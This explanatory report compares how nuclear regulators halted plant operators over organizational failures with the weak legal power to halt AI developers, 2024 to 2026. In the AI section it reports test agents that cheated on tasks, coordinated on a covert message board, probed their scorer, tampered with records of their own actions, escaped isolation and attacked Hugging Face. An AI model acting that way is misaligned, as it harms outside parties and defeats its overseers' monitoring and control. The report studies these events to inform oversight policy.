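The NRC's own inspection records provide a second piece of evidence. According to Gavrilas, the 2023 review found that plants with a pattern of findings sharing a cause were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within a year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have been a step toward an accident. Such a pattern is a useful warning sign, but plants with many findings are more likely to show one whatever their culture is like, so it may predict trouble mainly because it reflects how many faults inspectors have already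 found.

### The case for leaving culture alone

The organizational psychologists Gudela Grote and Johann Weichbrodt titled a 2013 book chapter "Why Regulators Should Stay Away from Safety Culture and Stick to Rules Instead." There are good arguments for this position. In the best-known account of organizational culture, by the psychologist Edgar Schein, a culture consists largely of basic assumptions that people share and pass on to newcomers. An inspector can't observe an assumption directly, and the NRC can't order anyone to change one, but it can check whether a company follows a rule. Morrow and colleagues also cite research suggesting that organizations with quite different cultures may be equally safe, in which case a regulator could do harm by pushing them all toward one model.

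There is also little evidence that regulators can improve safety culture even if they can measure it. A research review published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found a widespread belief that safety culture matters to safe operation, but concluded that regulators' role in fostering it "remains unclear."

The main reply is that a regulator that relies on rules still has to ask whether people follow them when no inspector is there. Peach Bottom's operators slept on duty even though rules already required them to be alert.

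A regulator can also look into that question without judging anyone's beliefs. An NRC inspection manual describes how the agency infers a company's values from its policies and programs, such as whether it finds safety problems, ranks them sensibly and fixes them. The Millstone order of October 1996 also dealt with conduct, since retaliation was already illegal. This approach seems better because managers can more easily dispute a claim that they have the wrong attitude than a record of reports they ignored.

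McKenna's team wanted the NRC to do more of this. One of its options was a regular safety culture inspection of about 60 to 80 hours at every plant, every two or three years. Felts, who ran the division in charge of reactor oversight, rejected that option in *Dispositioning of Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review Recommendations* (2023) because it appeared to go against the commissioners' 2004 decision. He supported better training for inspectors and a broader follow-up procedure, which a regional administrator could authorize when an inspection team found a problem with safety culture.

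### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to report on how to make its inspections more efficient. On May 23, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks." That instruction doesn't mention safety culture. But the NRC's program for tracking it was an obvious candidate for cuts, because inspectors and companies were spending time arguing over which of 23 causes to assign to faults of very low importance.

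Two weeks later, Gavrilas sent the commissioners three options: keep the program, reduce the 23 causes to the three cross-cutting areas, or end the program. Some outside parties wanted to end it because companies already monitor their own cultures. Gavrilas recommended the reduction and warned that ending the program would remove the only part of the process that tracks safety culture.

The commissioners disagreed about whether the NRC should try to measure safety culture. Wright (2025), then the chairman, called the program too subjective in *SECY-25-0045* but wanted the staff to "explore objective ways to evaluate safety culture." Nieh (2025), who had become chairman by the time of the decision, cautioned against that in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*. He argued that the NRC has few specialists in behavioral science and could learn enough from its resident inspectors, its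 follow-up inspections and industry organizations. He saw no need for the effort "absent any indication of safety culture issues."

Nieh is right that the NRC would struggle to build a good test of safety culture, and the research contains no threshold it could use. But he assumes that signs of trouble will reach the agency without a test. At Peach Bottom in the 1980s, the resident inspectors missed months of operators sleeping on duty, and INPO, which had seen serious problems with supervision, kept its ratings confidential.

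Crowell joined Wright in opposing the reduction because he valued the program's early warnings of decline (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*). Marzano supported it, but warned that extensive changes were acceptable only if the NRC could still detect declining performance (*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*). Together, the commissioners' written votes and NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) imply that the reduction passed three to two. In their January 2026 decision, the commissioners also told the staff to reconsider the thresholds or find another objective way to identify a pattern.

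They also made two changes to the Action Matrix. A White finding no longer counts if the company found the problem itself, and several White findings together no longer put a plant in Column 3. The immediate effect is probably small, since no plant had reached Column 3 that way since 2015. But Gavrilas had acknowledged that a plant with several White findings would miss the Column 3 inspection, in which the NRC independently asks whether safety culture contributed to the plant's problems. She suggested the NRC could use the follow-up procedure instead.

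On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved larger cuts to routine inspections. Together with earlier savings and proposed changes to security inspections, these cuts reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency justified the cuts by citing the industry's improved performance over 25 years. While the cuts were still a proposal, an NRC employee defended the inspections to CNN, saying, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

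The most important cut for safety culture is to the team inspection of how well a company finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners refused in 2023 to make this inspection less frequent, but it will now take place every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The staff had wanted to drop the separate team inspection and move its work into smaller annual checks.

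The commissioners also narrowed this inspection to companies' programs for correcting faults. Since 2006 it had also covered whether employees felt free to raise concerns, so the NRC may now ask about that less often at plants that seem to be running well. Inspectors will write up fewer minor faults. Unless the staff lower the thresholds, this will make patterns harder to see, as happened after 2015.

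More changes are likely. In July 2026 the NRC published a proposed rule on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). The commissioners have also decided that staff can change the Reactor Oversight Process without their approval, unless a majority of commissioners asks for a vote.

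## Two Japanese operators halted for organizational failures, 2013 to 2026

Japan created its Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in September 2012, after the Fukushima Daiichi accident. Within nine years, the NRA had barred two operators from moving toward restart because of how they ran their plants. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) never satisfied the NRA, and the government closed JAEA's Monju reactor. Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which had run Fukushima Daiichi, took two years and eight months to get the ban on its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant lifted.

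### The missed inspections at Monju

Monju was a prototype fast breeder reactor, a type meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. JAEA, a public research body under Japan's science ministry, ran it at Tsuruga in Fukui prefecture. The reactor rarely operated. It first started in 1994, and in December 1995 its liquid sodium coolant leaked and caught fire. According to World Nuclear News' *Japanese government says Monju will be scrapped*, the operator then tried to cover up the scale of the damage. Monju restarted in May 2010, but that August a refueling device fell into the reactor vessel.

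In September 2012 a government inspector noticed that JAEA had changed how often it inspected one sodium leak detector without updating its official maintenance plan. JAEA then checked all roughly 39,000 devices in the plan and found that 9,679 were overdue for inspection, a figure it later corrected to 9,847, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Overdue Inspections at Monju* (2013). The overdue devices included some in the highest safety class, such as a control panel for an emergency diesel generator.

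In December 2012, the NRA ordered JAEA to inspect the overdue devices and explain what had gone wrong. JAEA replied that it had inspected 55 devices in the highest class, but the true number was 50. The team writing the report had accepted the maintenance section's figure without checking the list. The error was small, but JAEA made it while trying to show that it could keep track of its inspections.

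NRA staff then visited the plant, read its records and interviewed people from executives to maintenance workers. They found that one section had lengthened the inspection interval for more than a thousand devices in a single day without the required evaluation. Another had improperly put off inspections 23 times in two years. One employee looked after 3,000 to 4,000 devices almost alone. Managers said they couldn't delay the tests because ministers had presented the schedule to Fukui's governor. They also said government reviewers kept asking why an idle reactor cost so much.

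The NRA concluded that JAEA's safety culture had deteriorated, mainly because JAEA hadn't recognized the problem until the regulator pointed it out. The NRA thought that many of the root causes JAEA had identified for six earlier problems at Monju were still there. But it found that Monju was in no immediate danger, since the reactor was cold and staff had by then inspected the most important devices.

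The missed inspection dates were unusually firm evidence for an organizational case, because anyone can compare the date of an inspection with the date in the plan, while deciding whether a manager tolerates carelessness takes judgment. The NRA still had to infer why JAEA had missed so many, and the interviews made its explanation plausible.

### What the NRA forbade in 2013

On May 29, 2013, the NRA barred JAEA from any work to advance the performance part of Monju's pre-service inspections, the official checks a reactor must pass before it enters full service. JAEA could still do the work needed to keep the plant safe. The ban would last until the NRA confirmed that JAEA had rebuilt its maintenance and quality assurance systems.

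The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Order for Measures Necessary for Safety* (2013) required JAEA's executives to provide enough people, equipment and money for maintenance, and to evaluate maintenance staff properly. It also required JAEA to have a system that accurately tracked the inspection of every device in the plan. On the same day, the NRA separately ordered JAEA to change its operating rules to put safety first and strengthen its safety culture.

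The NRA had just said there was no immediate danger, and it didn't have to claim one because Monju was already idle, as Millstone had been.

JAEA reported in September 2013 that it had dealt with all the overdue inspections, and in November that it had rebuilt its systems. NRA inspectors disagreed. They found violations in all four of their regular safety inspections in the year from April 2013, and in two of the four the following year. JAEA rewrote its report completely in December 2014. Inspectors then found that it had assigned many devices to the wrong safety class, so its maintenance plan was still unreliable.

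### Asking for another operator

On November 13, 2015, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) recommended that the science minister find another operator for Monju. The NRA (2015) argued that asking JAEA to correct individual faults was no longer enough, because JAEA as an organization lacked the ability to keep Monju safe. The NRA saw no reason to think JAEA could maintain a running reactor if it couldn't maintain one that was shut down.

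The NRA also argued that waiting had become a risk. As long as JAEA was the operator, the reactor would stay idle while its equipment aged and its staff left or lost their skills. JAEA had already brought in outside managers and borrowed expertise from power companies. The ministry, MEXT, had promised to supervise JAEA properly, and in 2013 it had set up a reform headquarters under the minister (MEXT, 2013). The NRA judged that none of this had worked and didn't expect that to change.

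The NRA gave the minister about six months to name an operator that could run Monju safely. If that proved too difficult, the minister was to rethink the whole project in a way that clearly reduced its risks. The recommendation had no legal force, but the ministry had to respond to it. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, the NRA had never before used its power to make such a recommendation.

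Replacing the operator makes sense when reform has failed repeatedly and the plant is getting worse. It also spares the regulator from judging another promise to improve. Neither American halt forced a change of operator. Peach Bottom's owner kept its license, and Millstone was sold only after the restarts, for reasons unrelated to safety.

One difficulty was that hardly anyone else knew how to run a reactor like Monju. JAEA's president, Toshio Kodama, told the NRA that "No entities other than the JAEA can manage Monju" (International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Monju operator unfit for purpose* (2015)). Kodama was defending his own agency, but he seems to have been right. By June 2016 a committee advising the ministry had only set out what a new operator would need (World Nuclear News' *New operator sought for Japan's Monju reactor* (2016)), and no new operator ever took over.

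A new operator might also have inherited the old problems. If staff missed inspections partly because of a political schedule and budget pressure, those pressures came from outside JAEA and could have continued under its replacement. The government had already reorganized Monju's operator twice since the sodium leak, in 1998 and 2005, and the trouble with quality assurance continued. In February 2010 the previous regulator had judged JAEA capable of restarting Monju safely, after receiving five reports on its improvements in nine years. Reorganizing an operator is a weaker measure than replacing it, but these attempts show that a new name and structure can achieve little.

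The government decided on December 21, 2016 to close Monju, more than three and a half years after the NRA's order. It cited the high cost of meeting the safety standards introduced since Fukushima. It expected decommissioning to take 30 years and cost more than ¥375 billion, or about $3.2 billion. The NRA's recommendation forced the government to make a decision, but cost was also a factor, as it had been for Millstone's Unit 1.

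JAEA then got the job of dismantling Monju. World Nuclear News' *Local opposition to dismantling of Japanese fast reactor* reports that Fukui's governor, Issei Nishikawa, said JAEA wasn't capable of doing that safely either. In response, the government promised joint supervision by several ministries, technical reviews by outside experts, and ministry staff stationed in Tsuruga, according to a Cabinet Secretariat outline. This was much like the outside supervision the NRC had required at Millstone. It was necessary because JAEA had already failed to look after an idle reactor, and Monju would be idle for decades. The NRA had started from that failure in arguing that JAEA was unfit to run the reactor at power, which is a different task from dismantling it.

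### The identity card and the intruder detectors

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Niigata prefecture, has seven reactors and is TEPCO's largest nuclear plant. By the time the NRA learned of two security failures there, all seven had been idle since 2012.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY 2020 Annual Report* describes how an employee used a colleague's identity card to reach a control room on September 20, 2020. The employee, who worked in the control room, couldn't find his own card, so he took the colleague's from an unlocked locker and gave the colleague's name at the gate. A guard compared his face with the card several times and let him pass despite some doubts. When the card failed an electronic check, a TEPCO security employee, who also had doubts, told a guard to store the man's own identification data under his colleague's name. Another guard recognized him and spoke up, but the man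 repeated the false name and reached the control room. TEPCO found out the next day, when the colleague's card didn't work.

This man worked in the control room, so he was probably not a threat himself. But at least three people suspected something and none stopped him, and a security employee had altered the identification record to fit the man, without the authority to do so. These failures matter because an intruder with a stolen card might have got through the same way.

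In January 2021 TEPCO reported that some of its intruder detection equipment had failed. Nuclear Engineering International reported that people could have entered the plant undetected at 15 locations since March 2020. TEPCO's security employees knew that the substitute measures weren't effective, but nobody improved them. TEPCO found no sign that anyone had broken in. The NRA gave the failure its first "red" rating, the worst of four grades. It said that the plant's organizational management had declined and that TEPCO had long failed to check whether its protective measures worked.

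### What TEPCO could not do, and how it got the order lifted

On April 14, 2021, the NRA prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so TEPCO could not load a reactor and restart it. The commissioners had also considered revoking TEPCO's license or suspending operation for up to a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRA's chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, argued that banning the transport of fuel would make it better protected. The ban did protect fuel that would otherwise have been moved, but it put pressure on TEPCO mainly by delaying the restart.

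The NRC had been more lenient over Peach Bottom's sleeping guards in 2007, when it let both reactors keep running. The failure at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was arguably worse, because guards can't respond to an intruder nobody has detected. But the NRA's decision was easier, because its order didn't take any reactor off the grid.

To get the order lifted, TEPCO had to analyze the causes of both failures, submit an improvement plan by September 2021, and then show through extra inspections that the improvements worked. DW's *Japan allows world's biggest nuclear plant to restart* reported that the NRA spent more than 4,000 hours inspecting the plant.

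In December 2023, the NRA's new chairman and another commissioner visited the plant, and nine days later they questioned TEPCO's president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, he described a new monitoring office, under his direct supervision, that observed how people behaved in security work. The office addressed the problem in the identity card case, in which guards had noticed something wrong but still let the man in. The NRA also reconsidered whether TEPCO was fit to run the plant, and found no reason to change its earlier conclusion that the company was fit.

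The NRA lifted the order on December 27, 2023. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, asked in *Operational Ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant Lifted* (2023) whether the NRA was qualified to make that decision.

TEPCO could then resume preparing for a restart, but took another two years to start a reactor. After fixing an alarm that had failed in a control rod test, it restarted Unit 6 on January 21, 2026, but soon had to shut it down again (Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Start Commercial Operations of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* (2026)). Unit 6 returned to commercial operation on April 16, about 50 days late.

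Unit 7 is still idle. In November 2026 TEPCO said it was behind schedule in building a facility to protect the plant against terrorism, which would delay the reactor's restart by more than a year, according to the Turkish news site Haberler (2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that builders had found uneven concrete in some of the main structures. TEPCO hasn't decided what to do with the other five reactors and may close Units 1 and 2 (American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026)).

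### The four halts compared

| | What the regulator found | What it forbade | What the operator had to show | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | Operators slept on duty and managers tolerated it | Running Unit 3, or starting either reactor | That it had an acceptable plan for safe operation and was carrying it out | Just over two years from the order to the restart vote |
| Millstone | Managers punished employees who raised concerns; the plant didn't match its design documents | Restarting any of the three reactors | That outside engineers had verified its corrections, and that employees could raise concerns freely | 20 months from the order on employees to Unit 3's restart; Unit 1 never restarted |
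| Monju | JAEA missed inspections of nearly 10,000 devices and didn't correct the causes | Work to advance the pre-service inspections | That it had rebuilt its maintenance and quality assurance and could track every device | JAEA never succeeded; the government closed the reactor after more than three and a half years |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | Staff let a man in on a colleague's card and left detectors broken | Moving nuclear fuel at the plant | That its security improvements worked, as confirmed by extra inspections | Two years and eight months to lift the order; two more years to restart Unit 6 |

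Peach Bottom was the only case in which the regulator ordered a running reactor to stop. In the other three, the reactors were already idle, and the regulators forbade either the restart or a step required before it. Four cases can't establish a rule, but keeping an idle reactor shut is easier to justify than stopping a running one, and it doesn't take away electricity the public was already getting.

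Monju also shows the value of a requirement that inspectors can check against records. JAEA twice told the NRA that it had finished the work, and each time inspectors examined its files and found that it hadn't. The NRC had less evidence at Millstone, where it relied heavily on interviews and surveys to judge whether employees felt free to speak. Records can't settle every question, because even after TEPCO proved that its repaired detectors worked, the NRA still had to judge whether the next guard who doubted a card would stop the person carrying it.

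## Organizational failures at AI developers and the legal power to halt them, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused some of its AI training twice in 2026 because of safety problems. It decided for itself when to stop and resume, since no American agency licenses AI developers the way the NRC licenses reactor operators. Most of the public evidence about organizational failures at AI developers also concerns OpenAI.

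### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company released former employees from the promise. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected their right to do so.

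Jan Leike, who had co-led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

The agreements mainly silenced people who had left, while Millstone's managers punished people who still worked there. But the threat to their shares could also have kept some current employees quiet, because an employee deciding whether to raise a concern will think about what happens if it goes badly and they have to leave.

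### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI started testing AI agents with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. (An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction.) OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet.

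METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later studied what the agents did. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be used to break in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

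The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. The agents therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked. On July 11 this effort turned into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined in, and some of them had recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

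OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents got into five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

An agent that cheats is more like a faulty valve than a sleeping operator, because the company built it and is supposed to find its faults. The agents' conduct is therefore not an organizational failure in itself. The comparison with Peach Bottom depends on whether people at OpenAI had signs of trouble and did too little about them.

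Some evidence suggests that they did. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." The agents had been organizing on the message board for more than two days before they attacked Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't monitored every training run or test in which models used tools. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

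However, OpenAI had acted on at least one similar warning, and had done much more with it than Philadelphia Electric did with the warnings it received. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the break-in, describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't caught, and the company used these failures to write new tests.

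*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed.

### What METR could and couldn't investigate

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

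OpenAI chose the dates METR would examine and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged considering that its report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in, and said this had influenced some judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its main conclusions.

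These conditions are fairly good for finding out what the agents did, and METR's account of that is detailed. But the report contains little evidence about OpenAI as an organization, because the company's own investigation, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents in training were all out of scope. METR didn't examine who at OpenAI had seen which signals or what their managers did about them, which is the sort of evidence Stello used for most of his case at Peach Bottom.

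METR was also in a weaker position than Little Harbor, the monitor at Millstone, which was backed by an NRC order. METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

### The three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no further details.

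The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

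Either account could be true, or both could be partly true. A company that lets outsiders study its most valuable research needs rules about what staff may tell them, and an employee with good motives can still break those rules. But OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, and a company that wanted to punish someone for candor could give the same explanation. The 1989 case at Millstone presented the same difficulty.

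The three dismissed employees wrote that they feared the way OpenAI talked about the firings, inside and outside the company, had chilled its culture of open disagreement about safety. As at Millstone, that could be true even if the company's account of the dismissals is entirely correct. The three aren't in the best position to judge, but an outsider could find out by interviewing the remaining safety staff in confidence, as Little Harbor did at Millstone.

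### Evidence from other developers

The other large developers have had similar trouble with their models, but less is public about how they handled it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disclosed incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It wants companies to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

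Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024. He said the practice conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was ending it.

The main complaints about Google and xAI concern missing safety reports. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international commitment by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without timely safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments. In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called xAI's approach to safety reckless after xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. The researchers worked for xAI's competitors, but it was easy to verify that the report was missing.

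Meta's closest parallel to Millstone involves its messaging service WhatsApp, not its AI models. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025, alleging that managers had retaliated against him for reporting security failures. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

None of this shows that OpenAI is worse run than its competitors. The number of known incidents at an AI developer is as hard to interpret as the number of allegations at a nuclear plant. OpenAI published more about its July incident than most companies would and invited outsiders to study it. However, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua.

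### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI first responded to the break-in by stopping its most advanced models from running in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected workloads one at a time and decided which could safely restart.

On August 18 OpenAI announced a slowdown in training as well. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company attributed the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

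The next pause followed a narrower failure. On September 20, an agent in a training run was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead) "assumed that the model could not access the live internet."

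OpenAI decided to resume only after it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested the system further by attacking it. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company later stopped giving its frontier models any access to the live internet during training.

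OpenAI deserves some credit for both pauses, which delayed research it badly wanted to do. It began the September pause because an assumption in its safety case had turned out to be false, before it knew of any serious harm. The NRC's shutdown of Peach Bottom followed similar reasoning, since Stello ordered it because he could no longer rely on something he had assumed.

But the company itself wrote the conditions and judged whether it had met them. It also treated both episodes mainly as problems of isolation, monitoring and model behavior. Neither pause depended on how managers had responded to earlier signals or whether staff felt free to object, and both ended within about two weeks, though some work stayed on hold. Philadelphia Electric had also wanted to restart within months, under a plan that attributed the problems to the plant, but the NRC made it examine its executives.

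On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run." It named aviation and nuclear power as industries with more rigorous safety cases. Under such a requirement, the developer would have to show that training is safe, as a reactor licensee must, but under OpenAI's present arrangements the developer would also decide whether the argument was good enough.

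Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, a safety committee of directors from its nonprofit parent can overrule OpenAI's managers and halt the release of a model. The committee is more independent than a manager with a launch date to meet, though its members are still OpenAI's own directors. It can halt releases, but most of the trouble in 2026 came from models in training or testing.

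Stopping the work is technically easy. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and also stops the output if the system itself fails.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that if a model's dangerous capabilities reach the Critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported. This promise is voluntary, and it depends on what the model can do, not on how well the company is run.

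When the promise came close to applying, OpenAI interpreted it narrowly. After determining on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it paused many Astra workloads but let others continue under its strictest security controls. That may well comply with the framework, which allows development to resume once the safeguards are specified. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reasons to, since the old version hadn't anticipated agents that attack other companies during a test. But a limit gives outsiders much less assurance when the company can reinterpret or rewrite it as the limit gets close than when somebody else enforces it.

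The promise may also have little legal force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a second document that sets out how the company complies with California and EU law. OpenAI says it uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires. If the promise to halt development appears only in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could argue that breaking it wouldn't violate those laws.

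### What governments can do

The table gives the position on December 5, 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Can it stop a developer's work? | Can an organizational failure alone trigger a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | It can take a model off the EU market, but has no clear power to stop training | Probably not |
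| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Only if the company itself judges the risk unacceptable | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No; the penalty is a fine | No, though it can lead to a fine |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No; the penalty is a fine | No, though it can lead to a fine |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | No | No |
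| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed in November 2026 | Possibly, if a judge orders it | Possibly, if the failure broke the law or created a public nuisance |

### The EU's power over a model

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a regulator the power to halt an AI developer. Article 93 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask a company to restrict access to a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

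This power applies to products, and the Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Once a company sells a model in the EU, some of the Act's duties also cover its development, since the company must assess and reduce the serious, large-scale dangers that the Act calls systemic risks. But withdrawing a model from sale in Europe wouldn't stop the company from training its successor in California. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an internal model that couldn't have been withdrawn from the market because OpenAI hadn't released it.

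It is less clear whether the Commission could act because of an organizational failure. A developer whose managers ignored warnings might well have broken its duty to assess and reduce risk. But the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about one. The clause on restriction and withdrawal doesn't repeat that condition and requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate, so a lawyer for the Commission could argue that bad management is enough. But it would be odd if the Commission needed less evidence to ban a model than to ask for better safeguards, and a court would probably want some link between the management and a danger from the model.

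### The EU code on risk culture

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, addresses organizations much more directly. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. In the chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to promote a "healthy risk culture," and the code lists signs of one. For example, leaders set the right tone, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and the company acts on reports made through its internal channels. It also doesn't retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks, whether by dismissal, demotion, legal action or a bad evaluation.

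Another sign is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Northeast and Little Harbor relied on much the same evidence at Millstone, where it was useful but hard to interpret. The code doesn't set a threshold for acceptable survey results.

A company with a poor risk culture would be breaking its commitments under the code, but the code gives no one the power to halt it. Signatories promise to keep developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise covers both training and release, while the Commission's power to withdraw a model doesn't cover training. But the company makes that judgment itself, so the promise works much like the one in OpenAI's framework.

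OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

### The California and New York statutes

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the website TensorFeed. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal governance and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

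So an organizational failure can break this law. If a company promised in its framework that a senior committee would review every dangerous result and managers skipped the review, the attorney general could sue even if nobody was hurt. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, less than the NRC's fine at Peach Bottom.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, but the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents in the ExploitGym tests tampered with some records of their own actions, but it is debatable whether this made the incident, one of the most serious known in the industry, reportable. OpenAI could argue that the tampering was small in scale and showed no greater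 risk of catastrophe, while the state could point to the attack that followed.

The statute's protection for whistleblowers is stronger. It covers employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and forbids companies from retaliating against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That standard would have made Northeast's "shades of gray" defense of its hiring decision much harder to sustain.

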